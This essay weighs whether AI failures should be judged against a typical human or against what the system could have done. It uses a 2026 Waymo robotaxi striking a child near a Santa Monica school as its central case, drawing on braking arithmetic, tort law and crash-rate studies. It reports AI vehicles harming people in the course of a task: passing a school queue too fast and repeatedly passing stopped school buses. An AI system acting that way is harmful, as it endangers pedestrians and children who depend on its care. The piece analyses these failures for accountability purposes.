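# Should AI failures be judged against a typical human or against what the system itself could have done?

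## The two standards, and one crash judged by both

People commonly judge an AI system that has caused harm by one of two standards. Under the human-baseline standard, the question is whether a human driver, doctor or clerk in the same position would have avoided the harm. Under the capability standard, it is whether the system's sensors, computing power and software made a better outcome possible. Each standard needs a comparator, a real or imagined agent against whose conduct the system is judged, and much of the argument over particular accidents is about which comparator to use.

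The two standards can lead to opposite verdicts on the same event because machines and people have different strengths. A computer can start braking sooner than a human can, but it may not realize, as most adults would at once, that a row of parents' cars outside a school means a child might run into the road. Both points are relevant to a minor collision in California in January 2026, and enough figures are public to judge it by each standard.

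### What happened in Santa Monica

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its preliminary facts on 3 March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 am on 23 January, a driverless Jaguar belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school, turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the corner. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

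The NTSB places the impact in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one, so the car was 8 mph under the limit when it hit the girl at 17 mph. Some early commentary got the zone wrong, including College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, a newsletter piece whose writer visited the street. It says the car was speeding at 17 mph in a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, though, the car would have left the 15 mph zone only 1.6 seconds before the impact, and nobody has said publicly how fast it was going there.

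Waymo says in a blog post, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the initial speed but gives no impact speed, so Waymo is the only source for the other two figures for now. Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports that Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal vehicle regulator, has called on the company to release the video, partly to show what the child was doing before she came into view.

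That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry on 28 January under the heading *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Neither agency has published a conclusion. The NTSB's account is preliminary and names no probable cause, and the public record shows no sign that NHTSA has closed or upgraded its evaluation. Waymo has replied to a long list of questions from NHTSA. The public copy of the reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank.

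### The arithmetic of stopping

Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every foot of road. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, so a car braking equally hard over the same distance would stop completely if it started at √253, or about 15.9 mph. By Waymo's own figures, the car was therefore going about 1.1 mph too fast to stop before reaching the child.

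This calculation assumes constant deceleration, equally hard in both versions. It starts the braking at the same point on the road, although a slower car covers less ground while its computer reacts and so has a little more room. It reads "under 6 mph" as exactly 6, and a lower true figure would push the answer up towards 17. It also treats the girl as standing still. She came from the car's left and collided with its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path, and a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her without stopping. The last three simplifications all make the required speed look lower than it probably was. The calculated speed also leaves no safety margin, since the car would stop just as it reached her. At 15 mph the car would have used 225 of the 253 and stopped with about a ninth of the braking distance to spare. If the brakes delivered 0.8 g, a reasonable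 guess for a hard stop on a dry road, that is about a foot.

The same calculation applies to Waymo's hypothetical human driver. Slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph before hitting the child reduces the square of the speed by only 17² − 14², or 93. If both drivers brake equally hard, the human has a little over a third of the Waymo's braking distance, which at 0.8 g means starting to brake about a quarter of a second later. That delay matters a good deal because energy increases with the square of speed, so a car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph.

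On Waymo's figures, an attentive person could safely have passed that gap at about 12 mph and the machine at nearly 16, but the machine was doing 17. The human's limit is lower because the human starts braking later. At 17 mph, this delay adds 160 to the square of the impact speed (14² − 6²). It adds proportionally less at lower speeds because the car travels less far during the delay, so the human just stops in time at the speed *v* where *v*² + (160/17)*v* = 253, which gives about 12 mph. College Towns reaches much the same conclusion without the algebra, suggesting that the car's abilities let it take a tight street slightly faster than a reasonable human might.

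### Four cases

Judged against an attentive human, the car did well because it hit the girl much less hard than that driver would have. Under the capability standard, the question is why it was doing 17 mph past a line of vehicles that could hide a child, when slowing down slightly would have been enough. The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* asks the underlying question of whether it is reasonable to expect an automated car to avoid accidents that a human would likely have had.

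Two yes-or-no answers settle where any event falls: whether a human would have avoided the harm, and whether the system could have.

| | The system could have avoided it | The system could not have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| A human would have avoided it | Failure by both standards | Failure by the human baseline only |
| A human would not have avoided it | Failure by capability only | Failure by neither |

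The choice of standard matters in only two of the four boxes. If a tree falls on a moving car without warning, neither a person nor a machine is to blame. In the opposite box are the Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, a separate matter from the Santa Monica crash. Koopman, a safety researcher discussed below, thinks they may be ten times worse at this than human drivers. Waymo responded with a software update, on the assumption that the hardware was adequate. The update may not have worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports the regulator looking again in November 2026, because most of the reported incidents came after the fix. None of the cars hit a child, but if one had, the choice of standard would hardly have affected the verdict.

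Suppose a man has collapsed on an unlit country road. A car's thermal camera detects him at 150 metres, but the software dismisses the signal as a warm patch of tarmac and the car hits him. A human driver relying on headlights would have seen him at 40 metres and hit him too. The car did nothing wrong by the human baseline, but it failed badly by the capability standard because it had the information and 150 metres in which to use it.

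The two standards can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a delivery robot with cameras but no microphone rolls out from behind a hedge and collides with a cyclist who has been shouting a warning for several seconds. A typical pedestrian would have heard the shouting and waited, so the robot did worse than a typical person, even though it could not have avoided the crash with the equipment it had.

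Many people will feel that the robot's excuse is poor, because someone decided to leave out the microphone. That reaction is reasonable, and it shows that the boxes are less fixed than they look in the table. Which box a failure belongs in depends on which human the system is compared with and how much of the system one is allowed to change.

### Which human?

The average driver is the most familiar comparator and the easiest to beat. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay on how to measure the safety of automated vehicles, points out that the average includes drunk drivers, people who text at the wheel, seventeen-year-olds with learner's permits and eighty-year-olds who should have stopped driving. A system that never drinks or dozes has a large advantage over that group. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, made roughly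 this defense of the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymos, unlike many humans, keep to the speed limit in school zones, and that the collision would have been a lot more severe at a higher speed.

Waymo set itself a harder test than that. It compared its car with a reference driver model, a computer model of how an attentive human would respond in the same scenario. Waymo calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The modeled driver is never tired and never looking at a phone.

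Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, thinks this is still the wrong human to compare against. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects that the model measures how a driver reacts once the child is visible but leaves out how cautious the driver should have been beforehand. If so, the comparison assumes the human was driving at the car's own speed, which is what's in dispute. Koopman would instead compare the car to a "careful and competent driver", the attentive and skilled human that several driving regulations use as their standard. This driver reads the scene and slows before anything happens. Koopman writes that a child stepping out from between cars at that hour is an ordinary event at school dropoff.

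This is a strong point, and it doesn't depend on lidar or fast computers. Koopman applies the human-baseline standard, as Waymo did, but compares the system with a different human driver. On Waymo's comparator, the crash belongs in the lower left box of the table, where a person would have hit the child and the system could have avoided her. If Koopman's driver would have stopped in time, the crash moves up a row and becomes a failure by both standards.

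We can be less sure that driver would have stopped than the argument implies. With the reactions Waymo assumes, a human would have needed to slow to about 12 mph to stop in time. A driver who is expecting trouble may already have a foot over the brake, and so could be going slightly faster and still stop. But no one has published measurements of how fast careful people drive past that queue at 8:30 on a school day. The College Towns writer felt that cars there should creep, and thought 20 mph was about the most a reasonable driver could reach between the stop signs, but that was on a quiet Saturday. Koopman is probably right that a careful driver slows down, but the public evidence does not yet show that such a driver slows down enough to stop in time.

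An expert is a third possibility: someone who drives for a living and has the training and local knowledge that go with it. Changing Lanes treats Koopman's driver as more or less this person, observing that people judge a bus driver who hits a pupil far more severely than an ordinary motorist, and that robotaxis are commercial vehicles too. The two are worth keeping apart, because an expert can do things that care alone does not supply. A bus driver who knew the school's timetable might stay off 24th Street altogether at that hour. (Koopman, to be fair, told Axios that a careful and competent driver might have taken another route as well, so the line between them is not sharp.)

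A stricter human standard leaves more room for hindsight. Two good professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either being at fault, and if the standard is set only after an accident, every accident will seem to prove that the car should have gone slower. Changing Lanes raises this objection but rejects it for Santa Monica, because the crossing guard, the children and the stationary cars were all visible before the girl moved. That answers the objection about whether the car should have slowed, but not about how much, and here the difference between hitting the child and stopping short of her was about 1 mph.

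### What "could have" can mean

The capability standard is also ambiguous. On the narrowest reading, what a system could have done depends on what its software recognised at the time. Waymo says the car detected the girl immediately and braked hard. If that is right, the software running that morning could have done little more once she was in view. The more interesting question is whether, in the seconds before that, it had registered the school, the hour and the queue, and whether any of these affected its choice of speed. A machine may keep records that show this, which is an advantage over a human witness. NHTSA asked Waymo for 30 seconds of video leading up to contact, along with renderings of the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. It also asked how the cars detect school zones and groups of children. Waymo's answers to these requests are blank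 in the public file.

On a wider reading, the hardware stays as installed but the software can differ. The Jaguar's sensors could possibly have picked up the far-side door opening or the girl's legs moving beneath the cars, though the public documents do not settle this. The car's cameras did capture the queue, since the NTSB used their footage to describe it. Driving at 15 mph also needs no new equipment. So on this reading, the system could almost certainly have avoided the harm in Santa Monica. It is harder to show, without hindsight, that software should have slowed the car based on what the sensors had picked up before the child appeared.

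On the widest reading, a system is judged against what a feasible better design would have allowed, and nearly everything is open to change: the sensors, the maps, the rules for choosing a route, even the decision to drop passengers outside a school at the start of the day. Koopman thinks Waymo arguably should have stayed away from school scenarios entirely, given its trouble with the buses. NHTSA also asked why the school-zone behaviour was designed as it was, and asked for every relevant change over three years, including any planned for the following 120 days. On this reading, the delivery robot's lack of a microphone no longer excuses its failure, since microphones are cheap. The risk is that if "feasible" is read too loosely, the standard will fault every system, because someone can always imagine a better machine.

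Companies tend to prefer the narrow reading. Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, struck a car door that a driver had just opened, and Zoox called the contact unavoidable. It may have been, once the door started to move. Someone who also considers the time before that will ask whether a person was sitting in the parked car and whether the robotaxi could have given it more room.

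### Three legal terms

Disputes over AI failures often use two legal terms, negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The test is usually what a reasonable person would have done, which is close to the human-baseline standard. Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not anyone took care. In its pure form it needs neither standard. If the car injured the girl, then however well it braked, its operator pays for the harm.

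A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes its maker liable, and an injured person often proves one by pointing to a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used. This is the capability standard in its broadest reading. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a teaching note on the crash, suggests that Waymo's braking figures and its 14 mph comparison could lead a reasonable jury to find that the company was not negligent and its product was not defective. The finding on negligence is plausible if the jury accepts an attentive human as the right comparator. The finding on defect is harder to accept on that evidence alone, because a car can outperform a human and still be less safe than a feasible alternative. One possible alternative here is the same car programmed to pass a queue outside a school at 15 mph.

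## Deciding what the judgment is for and which standard is fair

Negligence and design defect are separate legal questions, even when they concern the same crash. Outside court too, the right standard depends on the purpose of the judgment.

In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (1998), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré made a similar point about causes. When a road accident leaves someone disabled, a doctor may attribute the disability to a medical condition, an insurer to the accident, and a court to the driver's misjudgement. A road-safety researcher may point to the broken surface, and an auditor to the council's lack of money for repairs. None of them is mistaken. They stop at different points in the same chain of causes because they are conducting different inquiries.

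### One crash, four purposes

Henry Bliss was the first American to die in a car crash. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo-led paper on what people may expect of drivers, uses his death to show how hard good driving is to define. On 13 September 1899, Bliss stepped off a streetcar near Central Park in New York and was helping his companion down when a car hit him. He died the next day. A parked truck had forced the car unusually close to the streetcar.

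Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, but he was acquitted because the death was unintentional. That inquiry was about blame, which has to be judged by what someone with that driver's view, brakes and warning could have done.

Compensation is a different matter, because somebody has to bear the loss even if nobody did wrong. In Honoré's example, a person who unavoidably trips a stranger is not to blame but still owes an apology and a hand up. Luck also affects blame and compensation differently. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) retells a story by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron in which two drivers glance at the same shoe sale. One drives on, while the other hits a motorcyclist, who sues him for $5 million. They were equally careless, but only one of them has a victim to compensate. Likewise, if it is wrong for a Waymo to pass a school queue at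 17 mph, every Waymo that did so is equally at fault, and the one that hit a child differs only in that there is a child to compensate.

Whether New York should have allowed cars on that street at all is a question about deployment. The natural comparator is whatever would have carried people otherwise, with its actual accident record. For a robotaxi, that means the drivers whose trips it takes over, bad ones included. Their average is too easy a test when a company wants to excuse a particular crash, but it is about right for deciding whether to issue a permit. (If robotaxis mostly replace taxis, the comparator should be taxi drivers.)

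A judgment can also help decide what to fix. Streetcar crews already called that part of the line "dangerous stretch" because of the accidents there that summer. Anyone trying to prevent the next one would have looked at the parked trucks, the position of the stop and the speed of passing cars, and would have cared little whether another driver would have done better than this one. This is the capability standard in its broadest sense. It can be severe here because nobody is imprisoned when a streetcar stop is found to be in the wrong place.

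Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish between what people expect drivers will do, what drivers ought to do, and what drivers could do to improve the roads over time. Separating "could" from "ought" suits developers, because they can list a possible improvement without admitting fault. The distinction is still sensible, but an improvement can move from "could" to "ought". Once an investigation has shown that a cheap change would prevent a type of crash, a company that doesn't make the change is open to blame for the next one. Waymo's trouble with school buses may be becoming such a case, now that NHTSA is looking again at whether the company's software update worked.

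### What "ought implies can" excuses

According to the principle "ought implies can", usually credited to Kant, nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. This seems to excuse the delivery robot's collision, since the robot had no microphone and could not have heard the cyclist shouting.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, explained in *The Common Law* (1881) why courts do not usually accept this kind of excuse from people. He imagined a man born hasty and awkward who is always having accidents and hurting his neighbours. The man's slips harm his neighbours as much as careless ones would, so the courts hold him to the standard of a person of ordinary intelligence and prudence, even if Heaven may make allowances for him. Holmes allowed exceptions for obvious incapacities. A blind man is not at fault for failing to see, but he must take his blindness into account when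 deciding what to do.

At best, the robot is in the blind man's position. It doesn't have to hear, but if it can't, it shouldn't come round a hedge at a speed that is safe only for someone who can. Unlike the blind man's condition, the robot's deafness was somebody's decision. "Ought implies can" doesn't excuse that person, who could have fitted a microphone. Similarly, a short-sighted man who leaves his glasses at home can't read the road signs, but he could have gone back for them before he set off. In both cases the duty applied earlier, and in the robot's case it fell on the person who left out the microphone.

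This reply is weaker if the designers had no idea that hearing would matter. In an earlier essay, "Responsibility and Luck", quoted in Ewing's *The Structure of Tort Law, Revisited* (2015), Honoré observed that people who are not up to a task often lack the judgement to see that they aren't, and that this need not be their fault. A company with a safety department has less of an excuse, since its job includes finding out what working on pavements requires, but even a careful company will fail to foresee some gaps.

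Gardner (2016), in *The Negligence Standard*, goes further and denies that "ought implies can" prevents anyone from being responsible. He imagines an official whose predecessor failed to deliver a report. The new official was not yet in the post and could not have delivered it, but must answer for it now. Gardner concedes that this may be unfair and so needs a good enough reason. His example supports a responsibility to put things right better than it supports blame, since few people would think worse of the new official. He also argues that someone who fails in a duty acquires a fallback duty to do the next best thing. If the robot's maker had a duty to keep the cyclist safe, it must now pay for the injury, whether or not anyone there deserves blame.

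### When ability creates a duty

"Ought implies can" means that someone ought to do something only if they can. The converse, that whoever can do something ought to do it, needs a separate argument. Suppose a lifeguard and a bystander who can barely swim both see a swimmer in trouble forty metres from a beach, and both only shout for help. People will condemn the lifeguard and excuse the bystander. The lifeguard's greater ability seems to give her a greater duty.

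Ability is not the only difference between them, though. The lifeguard accepted the job, and other people may have stayed out of the water because she was there. A competitive swimmer on holiday has the ability, but she hasn't accepted the job and nobody is relying on her. If the sea is calm, most people would say she ought to go in. If a current drowns one rescuer in ten, they would call going in heroic but would not demand it. So ability can create a duty by itself, at least when a life is at stake and the rescue is easy, but the duty weakens as the risk to the rescuer rises.

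The argument is stronger for an automated car, because the car is the source of the danger and the holidaymaker is only a possible rescuer. The burden of a precaution can often be calculated too. Slowing from 17 mph to 15 mph over the 200 feet before the queue in Santa Monica would have taken the Waymo about one extra second. A fair calculation has to include every time the car would slow down like this, since nobody knows in advance which queue hides a child. If a fleet passed ten thousand such queues a day, the total delay would be about three hours, spread over ten thousand journeys, which seems a small delay to accept for the precaution.

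At the other extreme, the law professor Andrew Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, imagines self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers but never go faster than 5 mph. A three-mile trip would take 36 minutes, compared with about seven at 25 mph. Woods says nobody would use such cars, however safe they were, and presumably people would keep driving themselves. The capability standard is therefore fair only if it takes into account how much less useful a precaution would make the system. Otherwise, a car would fail the standard after almost any injury on the road, because it could have been going slower.

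Another argument for the capability standard is that the developer chose what the system can do. A person's reflexes are mostly a matter of luck, but a Waymo brakes early because engineers worked on its braking. Honoré quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett: "I take responsibility for anything I make and then inflict upon the general public." Honoré thinks this also applies to someone who sells what another person has made. He also argues that those who control a situation and stand to gain from it must bear the risk of loss.

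These are good reasons for the company to pay, but they don't show that its car should be judged by the car's own abilities. The principle of rough and smooth applies equally to a company whose machine is slow and unintelligent, and to harms that nothing could have prevented. The developer's choice does add opportunity, though. Ewing draws on T. M. Scanlon's idea that people have less cause to complain about a burden if they had a good chance to avoid it. A developer with months of testing and the option of not launching had a much better chance than a driver with half a second to react.

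Developers have sought access to public roads largely by promising that their cars will crash less often than people do, so they have little reason to object if regulators hold them to it. But that promise concerns averages, and a fleet can meet it even if one of its cars makes an inexcusable mistake. Developers have also promised only to do better than human drivers, which may be far below what their systems can do. And it would be odd if a company could owe pedestrians less by promising less. The promise is a good reason to check a fleet's record before renewing its permit, but it has little bearing on who was at fault on 24th Street.

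### The case for the human baseline

A broken leg hurts just as much whether a person or a computer caused it. Holmes held that people could demand ordinary care from all their neighbours, even the awkward ones, and it is hard to see why the girl in Santa Monica should have a stronger claim because a computer was driving. Keating describes accident law as reconciling the freedom to do things that endanger others with other people's need for physical safety. If a pedestrian is entitled to a certain amount of safety, that amount should not depend on the type of driver.

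"The same care", however, can mean the same protection or the same effort. On Waymo's figures, a person would have had to slow to about 12 mph to stop before reaching the girl, but the machine only to nearly 16 mph. If the pedestrian's protection is what matters, the machine may drive faster. Judging by effort gives a different result, because watching every gap between parked cars for an eight-hour shift would exhaust a human driver but takes a computer almost no extra computation. A developer therefore has much less excuse for leaving it out. The argument from equal treatment shows that nobody should be worse protected because a machine has replaced a person, but not why they should be denied extra protection that takes so little to provide.

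Defenders of the human baseline also point out that people already accept a good deal of human-level risk. Keating cites a 1970 US government study which found that "good" drivers in Washington, meaning those with no accident in the previous five years, made at least nine errors in an average five minutes of driving. People tolerate this partly because nobody knows how to stop it and partly because most adults impose similar risks on each other. Honoré thought that holding people responsible for how their actions turn out was justified only if the practice was impartial, reciprocal and beneficial over time. Ewing reports that the legal philosopher Stephen Perry replied that, even among people, it is false that everyone gains. There is hardly any reciprocity between a nine-year-old pedestrian and a robotaxi company, because she cannot impose a similar risk on the company.

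People may also accept a risk for themselves that it would be unfair to impose on someone else, a distinction Keating relies on heavily. So the risk drivers accept from one another does not determine how much risk pedestrians must accept from a company. It is still relevant, because a town cannot call human-level risk outrageous if it lets sixteen-year-olds drive past its schools.

The objection Woods presses hardest is that it makes no sense to condemn a safer driver for harm that we excuse in a worse one. He calls the bias against machine decision-makers "robophobia", and his remedy is to ask what the alternative is. The measles vaccine gives some children flu-like symptoms, but leaving children unvaccinated is more dangerous. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut down the programme, but he announced nothing special about the thousand or more people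 who died in crashes with human drivers in the state that year. (Those totals prove little without mileage, since Arizona's drivers covered vastly more miles than Uber's test fleet.)

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, makes a related complaint in the BRINK interview *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?* He says a human driver who could not reasonably have stopped in time is not liable, while the maker of a safer machine faces the stricter rules for commercial products. He thinks this discourages people from adopting the safer technology.

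Woods is right about deployment. If a system does less harm than the drivers it replaces, banning it after one bad crash will probably lead to more deaths. But that comparison is little help in judging the crash itself. A surgeon with the best survival rate in the hospital may one day leave a swab inside a patient. The hospital would be foolish to replace her with a worse surgeon, but it should still compensate the patient and start counting swabs. Some of what Woods calls robophobia comes from judging a whole technology by one failure, but it is equally mistaken to excuse a failure because the overall record is good.

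Woods even thinks we should sometimes hold machines to a lower standard than people, because machines improve faster. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and automated cars would kill 120 a year for two years and 50 a year after that. Switching causes 40 extra deaths in the first two years but prevents 50 a year from then on, so it has saved lives overall before the end of the third year. Keating would object that the people who die early are not the people who benefit later, and that separate lives can't be added up as if they belonged to one person. Woods partly agrees. He says policymakers might reasonably reject cars that reduce deaths overall but increase them for one group. Children near schools could be such a group, and a good average for the whole fleet would not reveal the increase.

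Abbott sees the human baseline as temporary. He tells BRINK that once machines do most of the driving, people should be liable for accidents that a self-driving car would have avoided. This need not breach "ought implies can", because a person who can't brake as fast as a computer can still decide not to drive. The duty moves back to that earlier decision, as it did with the missing microphone. That is fair to someone who had a robotaxi available and preferred to drive, but much less fair to someone who lives where there are none.

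### Who is left to blame

A short circuit can cause a fire, but nobody can hold it responsible. Honoré reserves blame for agents who were capable of reaching a rational decision, and Gardner bases responsibility on the related ability to explain oneself by giving reasons. An engineer can use a car's records to help explain a crash, but the car is not explaining itself. Language models are a less clear case because they produce reasons on request, though these may not be what caused their behaviour.

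A system that learns from data may cause harm that none of its builders chose or foresaw, even though they all worked carefully. If the machine can't be blamed either, there is no suitable person to blame for a harm we would normally blame someone for. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

For compensation, the gap is easy to close. Gardner offers two ways to understand why employers pay for their employees' failures. The employer may have had its own duty to make sure its employees did theirs. Or it may be more like an insurer, which has to pay for the damage but was never responsible for preventing it. On either view an AI developer can owe the victim money, and on the second it would owe it even if its testing had been faultless.

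Blame is harder to place, but a company may deserve it when no individual employee does. Ewing uses work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit to argue that corporations can be responsible for what they do. One team might know that children run out from school queues while another sets the car's speed, and nobody may have the job of connecting the two. The company's organisation would then be at fault, even if every employee did their own work well.

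Suppose a car drives at a group of plainly visible children because of a defect that no reasonable test would have found. A human driver could be blamed, but here the families receive money and the company updates the software. That is a loss for those who wanted someone to admit having done wrong. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, offers a partial substitute. He considers how a person ought to act given their connection to an outcome, and leaves aside whether others may punish or blame them for it. A company can ask how it ought to act after a crash without waiting for a finding of fault, and one answer would be to release the video.

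Santa Monica is probably not a case of this kind, because someone at Waymo decided how fast the car should pass a line of vehicles outside a school, or decided to let the software learn the speed. They may have decided well or badly, but they can be asked for their reasons.

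## Building the human comparison

To judge whether a Waymo car drove past a school too fast, people will want to know what a human driver would have done there. One way to find out is to compare human and machine crash rates over millions of miles. The other is to take a single event, put a modelled human in the car's place and see whether the harm still happens. Because crash rates describe a whole fleet rather than conduct in a particular event, the same fleet can look excellent by one method and poor by the other.

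### Crash rates over many miles

The newest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's fleet with human drivers covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with 2023 crash records from the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Their results count every crash the cars were in, whoever caused it.

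| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate against the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

A robotaxi fleet's miles differ from the average human driver's, so the human figures need adjusting for factors such as road type. Across fifty US urban areas, the fatal crash rate on surface streets is 2.3 times the rate on freeways, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). The benchmark uses only surface streets because including freeway miles would make human drivers look safer than they are in town.

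Crash rates also depend on where and when people drive. Between midnight and 4 am, people crash at roughly two to six times their average rate, and Waymo does four times as large a share of its driving overnight as people do. Using traffic counts, Scanlon and colleagues estimated that people would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as average if they drove where and when Waymo's fleet does. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 70% or 75%.

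People crash more at 2 am partly because more of them are drunk. Adjusting the human crash rate for the hour therefore means comparing a robotaxi at night with a worse driver. That comparison is appropriate for deciding whether to allow robotaxis at night, but not for judging how carefully one car drove.

A federal estimate is that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo must report any crash in which someone alleges an injury. Waymo corrects for this on its public data page by dividing the human injury crash rate by 0.68. The page now covers 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for the fleet and 3.77 for human drivers, again a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes,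 so those are probably a little low.

An outside group funded by US insurers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar result with a different method. In its study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of every reported robotaxi crash from July 2021 to the end of 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had not been covered in expensive sensors, and the answer was yes for only 22%. Counting only those crashes, Waymo had 64 in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The judgments are subjective, and the mileage still comes from Waymo, but the company did not choose the method.

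The direction of these results is secure, but their size is less certain because it depends heavily on which drivers the benchmark includes. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The under-reporting correction explains some of that fivefold gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urbanized area, while Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets its cars use most. Both find the fleet much safer than human drivers in San Francisco, by 76% and 90% respectively.

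Fatal crashes are still too rare for a firm comparison. In the insurers' data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Over the 50 million miles studied, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average about one fatal crash and have roughly a one in three chance of none. Waymo had none, which is only weak evidence that its rate of fatal crashes is lower than that of human drivers.

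No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data to calculate its crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that files reports. This method can show that a fleet has an unusually small share of single-vehicle crashes, for example. But a fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers, with the same mix of crash types, would look normal.

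### What a good average leaves out

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that a good average safety record does not excuse an act that would be negligent in a human. Suppose a robotaxi drives through a red light in clear weather and hits a cyclist. A human driver who did the same would be negligent, even after forty years of faultless driving. Widen and Koopman want the law to hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care and to make the manufacturer responsible for any breach.

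Defenders of the averages can reply that a fleet runs one driving policy everywhere, so changing its behavior at one junction changes it at all of them. For example, an update that made the car brake whenever it was unsure of a signal might prevent ten red-light crashes a year but cause thirty more rear-end collisions that were just as bad. The cyclist would consider it negligent to leave the software alone, while everyone else would consider it sensible. The cyclist can also sue, but the people who were spared a crash don't know it, so a court that looks only at individual acts will never hear about the benefits. Mihailis Diamantis, another law professor, would even make the comparison of rates the test of liability.

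The argument about trade-offs is good where the trade-off is real, and a company that has measured it can produce the numbers. It doesn't excuse a defect that engineers could fix without making anything else worse. The complaint about unseen benefits is weaker than it looks, because a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes already gets credit for the crashes it avoids by having far fewer injured people to pay.

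Judging individual acts also wouldn't subject a company to an unmanageable number of inquiries. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, they thought the Waymo was the main contributor in five and perhaps in another five. At that rate, there would be much to discuss in a Widen and Koopman inquiry about once every five million miles. In most of the other crashes, someone else drove into the robotaxi, often from behind while it was stopped or slowing.

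Teoh and colleagues make a related distinction between how people actually drive on average, which their benchmark measures, and how well a human *could* drive. They regard both as legitimate questions. Answering the second requires a hypothetical driver.

### The driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over driving on motorways and let the person behind the wheel stop watching the road. It requires these systems to handle danger at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex gives two numerical reference models of such a driver to help decide which crashes that driver would have prevented.

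The simpler one, called the competent and careful driver model, works with fixed delays. When a car in the next lane starts to cut in, the modelled driver responds as follows:

1. The other car may drift up to 0.375 m either side of the centre of its lane. Inside this "wandering zone" the driver does nothing, because cars always wander a little.
2. Once the car leaves the zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
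3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking can begin.
4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, is under 2 seconds.
5. Deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², a hard stop, and stays there.

At 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit, a car covers 16.7 metres a second, so the human model travels about 19 metres in the 1.15 seconds before it brakes. A machine that needed only 0.3 seconds, a figure chosen for illustration, would travel 5 metres. Both need another 23 metres to stop, so the human model stops in about 42 metres and the machine in 28.

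In a cut-in the other car is moving too, so the relevant speed is the difference between the two cars' speeds. If a car doing 40 km/h moves in front of one doing 60, the gap closes at 5.6 metres a second. The human model avoids a crash only if the gap is at least 10 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone. The machine needs a little over 5. At a gap of 8 metres, the modelled human hits the other car at a closing speed of about 18 km/h, so by this test the crash is unpreventable. The machine would have avoided it with nearly 3 metres to spare. If the machine crashed anyway, the crash would count as a failure under the capability standard but not under the human baseline.

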